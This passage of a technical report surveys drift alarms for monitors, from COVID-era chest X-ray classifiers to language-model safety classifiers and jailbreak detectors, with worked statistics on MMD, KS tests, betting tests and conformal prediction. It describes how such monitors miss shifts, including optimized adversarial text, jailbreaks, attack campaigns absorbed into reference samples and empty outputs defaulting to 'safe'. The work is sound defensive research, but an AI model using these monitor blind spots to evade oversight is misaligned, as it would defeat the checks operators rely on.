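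Searching can also create false flags. In *HALLMARK*, giving GPT-5.1 access to databases of publications raised its recall from 84% to 97%, but raised its false positive rate from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* describes a detector with news search that used the same reasoning to correctly reject a video about an asteroid hitting the moon, because it found no credible reports of an impact. In the first minutes after a real event, before any credible reports had appeared, a detector that reasoned this way would reject a true post.

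Search results can be wrong, too. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model generated a claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks. Such articles may be a particular problem during a breaking event, when few reliable reports exist to outweigh them.

Finally, the model has to accept the evidence it finds. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models accurate evidence about claims they had judged wrongly without it. DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67% of its errors on claims where its verdict had varied between attempts, but only 41% where it had given the same wrong verdict every time. Models were more likely to accept the evidence when they lacked a fact or had an outdated one than when they were confidently wrong. This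 is encouraging for new events, unless the model confidently denies them, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture.

An operator could avoid searching by writing the news into the monitor's prompt, but the model might ignore that as well. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade answers against deliberately false reference answers. On one dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3%, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference. GPT-5, a newer model, was much better at following the reference, and its accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every dataset. The study tested false references rather than true reports of surprising events, but both contradict what the model learned in training.

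A monitor that used a language model only where simpler checks fail would cost less to run. Kim and colleagues first ran a rule-based program that looks up each reference, then passed only the unresolved ones to GPT-5.1. Together, the two steps caught 97% of invented references, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. They treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test. The program also relies on databases that list most genuine papers, and no comparable record exists for an event that happened an hour ago.

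## Detecting the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Nurses at Michigan noticed a problem with their sepsis model because it sent them more alerts. Staff get no such warning if an event changes a monitor's inputs but not its number of flags. A drift alarm can detect this kind of change by comparing recent data with older data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on a real event, the arrival of COVID-19.

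The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network checked each image for 14 conditions, including pneumonia. They ran the experiment on archived images, so no alarm reached hospital staff.

The pandemic changed the images in two ways. Hazy patches in both lungs, a typical sign of COVID-19, had been uncommon but became frequent from March 2020, and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. The pandemic thus tested whether software would detect changes that radiologists could easily see.

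### Four ways to look for a change

The most familiar method is to track accuracy. Kore and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and calculated an AUROC averaged over the 14 conditions.

The other methods need no labels. One compares the images after an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, has reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers. Another compares the classifier's 14 output scores for each image. The combined method rescales both lists and joins them, giving 526 numbers per image. In each case, a statistical test checks whether recent images differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

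### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), comes from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012). MMD is the largest difference between a function's average value on the old images and its average on the new ones, across a chosen family of smooth functions. It is large when some function in the family gives high values to the old images and low values to the new ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, no function in the family will separate their averages by much.

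In practice nobody has to search, because the answer depends only on how similar the images are to one another. A formula called a kernel measures the similarity of two images, a and b, from their lists of numbers:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two lists, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. Then

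MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The first two averages leave out comparisons of an image with itself. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the old images, 0.64 among the new ones and 0.55 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.14. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0.

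A permutation test shows whether 0.14 is unusually large. The software pools all the images, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates MMD², for example 999 times. If 19 of the 999 shuffles give 0.14 or more, the p-value is (19 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.02. Kore and colleagues counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detected change.

With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But that guarantee applies to the lists of numbers the images are compressed to, not to the images themselves. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), whose procedure Kore and colleagues followed, points out that different images can compress to the same numbers. Compression can therefore remove a change before the test is run.

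### The first wave

For the COVID-19 test, Kore and colleagues compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between them. They then moved both periods forward and repeated the comparison. AUROC stayed roughly stable through the first wave. The combined method detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay.

The 30-day periods probably explain some of the delay, because one week into a shock, only about a quarter of the images come from after it began. In simulations with handwritten digits and small photographs, Rabanser and colleagues found that such partial changes are hard to detect. With 500 images, a test on the classifier's outputs detected 82% of changes that affected every image, but only 44% of those that affected one in ten.

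Moving the earlier period forward also means that it starts to include affected images about two months into a shock. The test may then stop finding a difference, even though the new images still look unlike those used to train the classifier. A fixed reference sample from before the event would avoid this problem.

Grouping too much time together can hide a shock. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no overall shift for the pandemic, but when they used 14-day windows, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave.

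Kore and colleagues did not correct for running many tests. At a cutoff of 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The main result is unlikely to be due to chance because it matches the pandemic's timing, but a single p-value just below 0.05 would be weak evidence. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the cutoff falls to 0.0025, which makes real changes harder to detect. The operator must also know the number of tests in advance, which is difficult for any continuing stream, including the inputs to a language-model safety classifier.

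### Young patients, old patients and sample size

Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in the patient population by replacing part of the newer sample with images from a single group of patients. Each sample this time had 4,000 images. The combined method detected the change when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference, and they warn that drift alarms may work better for some groups than for others.

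The paper's definition of an increase, the percentage of the sample replaced with patients from one group, exaggerates this difference. Patients aged 18 to 35 made up only 6% of the hospitals' patients, so replacing 5% of the sample raised their share to 0.95 × 6% + 5% = 10.7%. Patients over 65 made up 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share to 0.70 × 62% + 30% = 73.4%. The detected increases were therefore 4.7 and 11.4 percentage points, a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 6. The real ratio could be higher, because 5% was the smallest replacement tested. The method was also less sensitive to outpatients, who made up 19% of patients, than to inpatients, who made up 57%, so small groups are not always easier to detect.

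When the researchers replaced some of the images with X-rays of men, samples of 500 images never gave a p-value below 0.1, but samples of 4,000 gave a significant result once 40% had been replaced. If half the patients were men initially, that replacement would raise their share to 70%. The COVID-19 test succeeded with only 500 images, which suggests that the pandemic changed the X-rays much more than a large shift in the sex ratio would.

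Larger samples take longer to collect. The archive averages about 4,000 images a month, so these hospitals could collect 500 in four days but would need a month for 4,000. The surge in sepsis alerts at US hospitals also took about a month to develop. A small hospital might need several months to collect 4,000 images.

### Comparing inputs or comparing outputs

In most of these simulations, comparing the classifier's outputs worked nearly as well as the combined method, and it uses scores the classifier already produces. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that this comparison can miss some changes almost entirely. They tested chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, varying either the prevalence of the condition or other features such as the patients' sex or the scanner.

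On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio, no better than the expected rate of false alarms. Comparing inputs missed more than half of the changes in prevalence, even with 1,000 images. A detector that used both comparisons detected over 80% of nearly every type of change with 1,000 images.

These results make sense given what each method measures. If pneumonia becomes more common, a pneumonia classifier gives more high scores, even though much of each image still looks the same. A higher share of women among the patients changes the images but may not change the pneumonia scores. Kore and colleagues' classifier scored 14 conditions, and the pattern across those scores may reveal more about who the patients are than a pneumonia score alone.

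The method used to compress the images also matters. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes in the sex ratio best with self-supervised networks, which learn to represent images without diagnostic labels. With these networks, they detected an average of 85% of such changes using 250 images and all of them using 1,000. The two studies simulated different changes, so their results are not directly comparable, but 500 images may be enough with a better network than Kore and colleagues' autoencoder.

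Using both inputs and outputs can also help an operator choose a repair. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs, resample the old images to match it, and compare the inputs again. If the difference disappears, they attribute the change to prevalence, and the odds correction described earlier may be enough. If the difference remains, the correction could make the scores worse. With 500 images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of the changes that were only in prevalence.

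A new disease would be harder to identify because the estimate of prevalence assumes that X-rays of ill patients look the same as before. COVID-19 changed both how many people were ill and what their lungs looked like.

### Changes that do no harm

A drift alarm can be correct even when the monitor works as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of the same objects taken from different angles. Their test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

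Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created changes that could not affect a classifier's answers at all. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, h, and then calculates its scores as weighted sums:

scores = W × h + b

Because there are far more internal numbers than scores, many changes to h leave every score the same. If a score were h₁ + h₂, for example, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ would not affect it. Badea and colleagues made changes of this kind in three sizes for each classifier, and the classifiers' predictions stayed the same to at least 12 decimal places. MMD on a compressed version of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the scores raised none.

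The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, using ten types of change, such as blur, rotation and brightness, at three strengths each. The alarm on the internal numbers detected 97% of these changes, and the alarm on the scores detected 52%. The researchers measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome, where lower is better.

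The more sensitive alarm predicted this kind of harm poorly. Predictions based on the size of the internal change were no better than assuming that each type of alteration did the average amount of harm. Predictions based on the average change in the classifier's probabilities had an error 54% lower than that assumption, partly because the Brier score is calculated from those probabilities.

The ranking reversed for loss of AUROC. MMD on the internal numbers reduced the prediction error by 43%, while the average change in probabilities increased it by 63%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers added it after the main analysis, but it suggests that an operator has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing an alarm.

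An alarm on internal numbers can also miss harmful changes. In a follow-up with two other types of network, Badea and colleagues shifted all the scores by a fixed amount. The four larger shifts made the Brier score worse, and the alarm on the scores detected all four, while the alarm on the internal numbers detected none.

All these changes were artificial, so the percentages do not show how often a real event would be harmful. The two original classifiers also had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. The two networks in the follow-up exceeded 0.75, and the harmless changes again set off only the alarm on the internal numbers.

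### Harm that an average hides

An average over 14 conditions can hide a serious problem with one of them, so the stable AUROC in Kore and colleagues' study does not show that COVID-19 was harmless to the classifier. If the AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.80 to 0.66 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. When the researchers simulated an increase in patients from one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

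AUROC can also stay stable while the number of flags rises sharply, as seems to have happened with the Epic sepsis model. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so a classifier that failed to recognize it would not necessarily score lower.

Subasri and colleagues found that a model's performance fell sharply for particular groups of patients. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test called BNP, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Checking every group separately would reveal such drops, but Kore and colleagues found that results for individual conditions were very noisy and hard to track.

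### Whether to raise an alarm when accuracy looks stable

Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor the inputs to their AI models even when accuracy seems stable, because the accuracy figure may be out of date or wrong. According to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* (2025), checking a diagnosis can mean following a patient for years. Software that labels images automatically may also make more mistakes after the inputs shift.

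A hospital that labels a small sample by hand can also misjudge its classifier's error rate. Suppose it checks 90 outpatients and 10 inpatients each month, matching its usual mix, and the classifier is wrong for 5% of outpatients and 20% of inpatients, for a measured error rate of 6.5%. If a pandemic keeps outpatients away and inpatients rise to 60% of the total, the true error rate becomes 14%. The monthly check will still give 6.5% until someone changes the sample to match the new mix, and a drift alarm would be a reason to do so.

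Alarms take up staff time, and people may start to ignore them if most turn out to be harmless. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring system on 898 chest X-rays at one National Health Service site in Britain. The system marked 78 images as unusual, mostly because of quality problems such as poor positioning. These findings were useful, but the method sets its threshold so that slightly under a tenth of images will always exceed it, so it would mark about as many in a month when nothing had changed.

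Those 78 flags were each for a single image, and a drift alarm should interrupt staff less often. One test a week at a cutoff of 0.05 would give two or three false alarms a year. If a radiologist labelled 200 images after each false alarm, that would be about 520 images a year, or 1% of an average year's images in Kore and colleagues' archive. But a hospital that ran 20 such tests a week, for different AI products and patient groups, would get about one false alarm a week.

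The amount of work also depends on how staff respond. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then having people label the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, people had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images, so 10 to 100 labels could be enough for a sample of 10,000.

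Subasri and colleagues used alarms to trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 over a model that was never updated, which is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the original model's AUROC would have to have been 0.56 or lower, but it was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses they describe.

Badea and colleagues recommend a more cautious response. If only the classifier's internal numbers have changed, staff should check for causes such as a new scanner or a fault in image processing. They should not send cases to human review, recalibrate the classifier or return to an earlier version unless its outputs or newly collected labels also point to a problem, or a rule agreed in advance requires it. So in a shock like COVID-19, labelling new X-rays quickly matters as much as raising the alarm quickly.

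## Statistical drift alarms for language-model safety classifiers

Kore and colleagues compared X-rays a month at a time. A classifier that screens requests to a language model may score thousands an hour, so an operator could check for drift after every request, using only the scores the classifier already produces. Leong tested how quickly an alarm based on these scores responds to drift and how often it goes off when there is no drift.

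### Four classifiers and five shifts

Each of the four classifiers reads a prompt and outputs the probability that it is unsafe. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, and Leong fine-tuned both on a public safety dataset. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma are about a hundred times larger.

Each test stream begins with 500 harmless prompts and then switches abruptly to 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

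- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had rephrased
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful requests inside long conversations
- jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, from public databases
- harmful prompts followed by a string of text that a program had optimized to fool a classifier

Leong ran each combination of classifier and shift with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. Each run also had a control stream of only harmless prompts.

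### The largest gap between two sets of scores

The alarm uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the most recent scores with a fixed set of reference scores. For any score s, the operator can work out what share of the recent scores is at or below s, and do the same for the reference scores. The statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares at any s:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

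Suppose 95 of 100 reference scores are at or below 0.5, but only 75 of the 100 most recent scores are. The gap at 0.5 is 0.20, so D, the largest gap at any score, is at least 0.20. D would be 0 if the two sets were identical and 1 if every score in one set were below every score in the other.

Two samples from an unchanged stream also differ by chance. For a single test, the gap needed for an alarm is approximately

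gap needed = √(−ln(α / 2) / 2) × √(1/n + 1/m)

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and n and m are the numbers of scores in the two samples. With α = 0.05 and 100 scores in each, this is 1.36 × 0.141, or about 0.19.

Suppose 5% of ordinary prompts and all prompts related to an event score above 0.5. If the event accounts for a share e of the traffic, the share of scores above 0.5 rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95e, a gap of 0.95e. That gap reaches 0.19 when e is about 20%, so an event that made up one prompt in ten would usually go unnoticed. In Leong's simulations, the alarm with a window of 100 similarly detected at least 80% of shifts only when the new prompts made up 20% or more of the traffic. At 20%, detection took 365 prompts on average.

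### Why constant checking needs a stricter level

Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The imagined platform with 1,000,000 posts a day fills 10,000 separate windows of 100 posts, so it would get about 500 false alarms a day. To average only one in 100 days, it would have to set α to one in a million. The gap needed to trigger an alarm would then be 0.38, and the event in the example would have to reach 40% of traffic.

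Larger windows work better for a busy platform. With 10,000 scores in each sample, a gap of 0.03 gives the same false-alarm rate, so the platform could detect an event that made up 3.3% of its traffic. Its posts would fill such a window in 14 minutes, while a small company might need weeks to collect that many.

The formula doesn't apply exactly to Leong's alarm because its window moves forward one prompt at a time, so successive tests share most of their data. Leong instead sets the alarm level by running 50 streams without a shift, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those maxima. Using the maximum accounts for repeated checking, but only over streams of similar length, here at most 500 prompts. The level also depends on the few highest of the 50 values, so chance affects it considerably.

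A larger reference sample makes the alarm more sensitive. In one test on DeBERTa, the alarm level was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500. In the example above, that would reduce the share of traffic needed to set off the alarm from 31% to 20%. When rephrased harmful prompts made up 30% of the traffic in Leong's test, the alarm went off in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference and in all 10 with the larger one.

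### Betting that the stream has changed

Operators can also use a sequential test, which remains valid however often they check the result. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains one kind as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and, before each new item arrives, bets that the stream has changed. When the item arrives, the operator calculates p, the share of earlier items that were at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

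One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. An unusual item with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. In an unchanged stream the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the chance of ever multiplying one's money by c in a fair game to at most 1/c. An alarm that goes off when the gambler has turned $1 into $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off in an unchanged stream, even if it runs for years. Nine items in a row with p = 0.05 would set it off.

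This alarm takes longer to go off after a long quiet period. The average gambler still has $1 after 100 ordinary items, but only because a few have had lucky streaks. A typical gambler who kept making the same bet would have about one cent left and would need far more evidence to reach $20. Prinster and colleagues reduce this delay by splitting the money among three options: betting on low values of p, betting on high values, and not betting.

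Leong tried starting a new gambler at every prompt and keeping the latest 50. Each gambler has to reach $1,000 instead of $20, because any of the 50 could reach $20 by luck. The guarantee also no longer covers an unlimited stream. With the same settings for all four classifiers, this method gave false alarms on at most 1% of streams, but it detected only 57% to 77% of shifts for the two larger classifiers.

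A simpler betting test, with one gambler, detected the shift in all 120 streams that Leong tried and gave no false alarms on 40 streams without a shift. It took an average of 35.7 prompts to detect the shift, compared with 27.5 for a KS alarm with the same 500 reference scores. The advantage of betting is therefore its control of false alarms. That control weakens if the operator has to estimate the normal average score. In Leong's simulations, estimating it from 500 prompts raised the false alarm rate from under 1% to between 1% and 4.5%.

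### Results of the 800 runs

The KS alarm eventually went off in every shifted stream. Leong counts a run as a successful detection only if the alarm went off after the shift and did not go off on the control stream. This happened in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs all failed because of false alarms, which occurred before the shift in 68 runs and on the control stream in 45, with seven runs having both.

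The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100, and 45.6 with a window of 200. By the time of a typical alarm, about 40% of the smaller window came from the new source. The delay varied a great deal between classifiers, as these averages over both window sizes show:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
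| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimized text | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The optimized text was the hardest shift to detect with DeBERTa's scores and the easiest with Llama Guard's, so an operator who replaces one classifier with another should test the alarm again. Leong did not test why the classifiers differed.

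Between 2.0% (Text-Moderation) and 9.5% (DeBERTa) of the control streams, each containing 500 prompts, set off a false alarm. The imagined platform receives a million posts a day, equivalent to 2,000 such streams, so it would get about 40 to 190 false alarms daily at the same alarm level. These rates may be slightly too low, because the prompts Leong used to set the alarm level included those in the control streams.

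### False alarms on mixed traffic

All the control prompts came from a single dataset, whereas real users ask for many different things. Leong therefore built a more varied stream by adding conversations with an AI assistant, programming questions and creative writing. DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although the prompts were supposed to be harmless. Resetting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

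This stream imitates production traffic but may be easier than real traffic, because Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. An operator's traffic would still contain such prompts, and their number would vary from hour to hour.

A small mismatch between the data used to set an alarm's threshold and ordinary traffic can make the alarm useless. Sandoval and Topcu tested an alarm that counts a classifier's low-confidence verdicts. These made up 6.1% of the data used to set the threshold and 7.3% of the ordinary traffic that followed. The alarm went off in all 90 streams that had no shift.

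Recalibrating is harder during a real event, because harmless traffic changes too. After an earthquake, people ask about aftershocks and missing relatives, and last week's sample contains few such questions. For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference sample that moves forward in time, but that sample can come to include harmful traffic. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of simulated attack campaigns, adding each campaign to the reference after repairing the monitor. In two of the sequences, the last campaign set off no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% of the reference in one and 54% in the other.

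### A changed mix is not lost accuracy

Leong's reference prompts were all harmless, and most of the shifted prompts were harmful. A good classifier gives these two groups very different scores, so the alarm often went off because the classifier was telling them apart correctly. As Leong acknowledges, the experiment measures how well the alarm detects a change in the mix of prompts, not a loss of accuracy.

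The shifts also did not come from world events, and some were not what their names suggest. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers read only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long conversations. In a sample of the rephrased prompts, 14% to 20% were refusals by GPT-4o. The jailbreaks were real, but Leong inserted them at a fixed point and did not show that they were newer than the classifiers' training data.

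The earthquake example from the start of the report shows how poorly these alarms can track harm. Suppose the platform compares only the share of posts above its flagging threshold, using a single test at the 5% level. When a tenth of harmless posts are unfamiliar, that share rises by 0.9 percentage points, which the test can detect with about 46,000 posts in each sample, or just over an hour of traffic. When familiar scams triple, the share rises by only 0.18 points, and the test needs more than a day of posts. When 500 scams of a new kind all get past the monitor, the number of flags barely changes, so the test has almost nothing to detect.

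An alarm that monitors the classifier's internal numbers might detect such posts. Maximum mean discrepancy, the test used on the X-rays, detected all 120 shifts in Leong's tests, but most of these shifts, too, were from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

The study has one author, Leong, and its October 2026 version lists 19 corrections. Two of them fixed errors in the alarm code. When Leong reran all 800 runs with the corrected KS alarm, the detection rate changed only from 86.6% to 86.8%, so the main result does not depend on the error. He also withdrew an earlier claim that betting tests are better at detecting weak shifts, because that apparent advantage came from giving the KS alarm a smaller reference sample.

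Operators must also count an empty response from a monitor as a failure, because software may turn it into a default score of "safe". When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens, they returned no valid scores.

### Conformal prediction after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator may want the monitor to abstain on prompts it can no longer judge reliably. Conformal prediction is a way to select those prompts by replacing the monitor's single label with a set of plausible labels, which can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The monitor abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. COMPOSER, the sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate, uses a version of this idea.

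Leong starts with 300 calibration prompts whose correct labels are known. For each, he calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label, so a high value means the classifier did badly. He sorts the values from lowest to highest and uses the 271st, just above 90% of the way up the list, as the threshold q. For a new prompt, the set includes every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

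Suppose q is 0.35. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80% probability of being unsafe, the value for "unsafe" is 0.20 and the value for "safe" is 0.80, so the set contains only "unsafe", whose value is below q. At a probability of 50%, both values are 0.50, which is above q, so the set is empty and the monitor abstains. Coverage is the percentage of the time that the set contains the correct label, and it will be at least 90% if new prompts resemble the calibration prompts.

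A shift in the inputs removes the coverage guarantee. When Leong switched to rephrased harmful prompts, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard.

The standard remedy is to give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic when calculating q. The correct weight is

weight = how common such a prompt is in new traffic / how common it was in old traffic

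Nobody knows these frequencies, so Leong trained a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. If it gives a calibration prompt a 20% chance of being new, that prompt's weight is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. He kept all weights between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme values.

This weighting failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The second classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it classified every calibration prompt as certainly old, and every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. When all the weights are equal, q barely changes and the monitor does not adapt. The software gives no error message.

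The probable cause is the length of the embeddings. Llama Guard represents each prompt by 4,096 numbers, but Leong had only a few hundred prompts. With more numbers than prompts, a classifier can nearly always find a combination that separates two groups, even if the groups differ only by chance. To check this, Leong divided harmless prompts at random into two groups and trained the second classifier on Text-Moderation's embeddings. It classified 94% of its training prompts correctly, but on other prompts its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. Length is not the whole explanation, because DeBERTa's embeddings are as long as Text-Moderation's, yet reweighting raised DeBERTa's coverage on rephrased prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%.

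Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, reweighting failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both. He measured this improvement only on the jailbreak prompts.

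High coverage can also be useless, since a monitor that always outputs "safe or unsafe" has 100% coverage but abstains on every prompt. Leong did not measure how often the monitor abstained. His calibration prompts were all harmless, and he labelled all the new ones harmful, so coverage after the shift is the share of new prompts whose set includes "unsafe". Raising q adds "unsafe" to more sets, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Some of the recovered coverage may therefore have come with many more prompts for people to review.

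### Combining the alarm with reweighting

Prinster and colleagues developed WATCH, a method that runs two betting tests side by side and uses reweighting to avoid unnecessary alarms. The first test checks only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration data to match the new inputs. The second test compares the model's predictions with the true answers and raises an alarm if the errors are still unusual after reweighting.

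The combination of alarms also suggests a cause. If only the first test raises an alarm, the inputs have changed in a way the model can handle. If both do, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to help. If only the second does, the relationship between inputs and answers has probably changed, as it would if a platform rewrote its rules.

On three datasets covering medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 items. An earlier method that tracks errors directly took three to five times as long with the same 1% limit on false alarms. WATCH also did not raise an alarm for a mild change in the medical data that set off an ordinary betting test.

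But WATCH needs the correct label for every item it checks, so late labels delay its alarm. It would also have trouble when harm is rare. On the imagined platform, a random sample of 190 posts would usually contain no harmful ones, and so would provide no information about missed harm. Prinster and colleagues did not try WATCH on language-model safety classifiers. To work on them, it would have to estimate the same kind of weights that failed in Leong's experiment, so an operator should first check that the weights are not all the same.

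### Newer alarms aimed at harm

Sandoval and Topcu's alarm needs no labels while it runs, because it uses the classifier's internal numbers to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. They compared it with a KS alarm on traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. In each stream, they added one new category of harm and raised its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. Both alarms detected all 100 shifts. Sandoval and Topcu's alarm typically went off when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic, and the KS alarm went off about 1,200 items later, at 13.4%.

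Their alarm also went off in 14 of 90 streams without a shift, while the KS alarm went off in none. The researchers had allowed each alarm a false alarm rate of up to 30%. A more sensitive KS alarm might have been just as fast, so the comparison does not show that the error estimates are a better signal. Their alarm requires access to the classifier's internal numbers, and companies that rent a classifier from another firm often lack that access.

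*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an alarm on the whole stream can miss harm concentrated in a small part of it. Suppose posts about one religious group make up 2% of a platform's traffic, and an attack causes the monitor to flag 45% of them, up from 5%. The share of all posts flagged rises by only 0.8 percentage points. A window of 100 posts about the group, which this platform would receive in about seven minutes, would reveal the 40-point rise among them.

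DriftGuard therefore tracks attacks on identity groups separately, along with changes in wording, the model's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the amount of harm it misses. It starts an update as soon as any of seven measurements crosses its limit. Using separate measurements finds more problems but, like the repeated tests on the X-rays, also raises the chance of a false alarm. Missed harm is the most useful of the seven measurements, but in the experiments it was calculated from true labels. Xin and colleagues suggest that a platform could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead.

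A compromise is to have people label a few items and a language model label many more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that this considerably shortened the time to an alarm when the monitored model was answering questions, and that more accurate labelling models worked better. But a labelling model may become less accurate when a major event happens after its knowledge cutoff. People would then need to label some posts about the event to detect the model's errors.

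## Retraining a jailbreak detector every week

A monitor stays the same after a drift alarm until someone updates it. An operator can also update it on a fixed schedule, without waiting for an alarm. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such schedules on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They also tested whether a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks by training on its own labels.

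### Ten simulated jailbreaks a day

The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. The harmless requests are real, dated messages to a public chatbot. Privacy rules keep researchers from using AI companies' traffic, so Piet and colleagues simulated most of the attacks using archived copies of a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked.

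For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. They weighted about half of the draws in proportion to each jailbreak's net votes, to imitate novices who pick a well-known one. They weighted the rest in proportion to how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest ones. The posted jailbreaks were templates with a gap for a harmful request, and the researchers filled each gap with a different request, which gave them 3,000 prompts. They also checked and relabelled a collection gathered on forums and similar sites, and took about 900 more prompts from it, keeping their original dates.

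Votes show what was popular on one website, which may differ from what people sent to chatbots. Each template entered the simulation only on the day it got the most votes, so the data leave out its earlier, rarer use. The number of simulated attacks is the same every day, so the data contain no surge in attacks.

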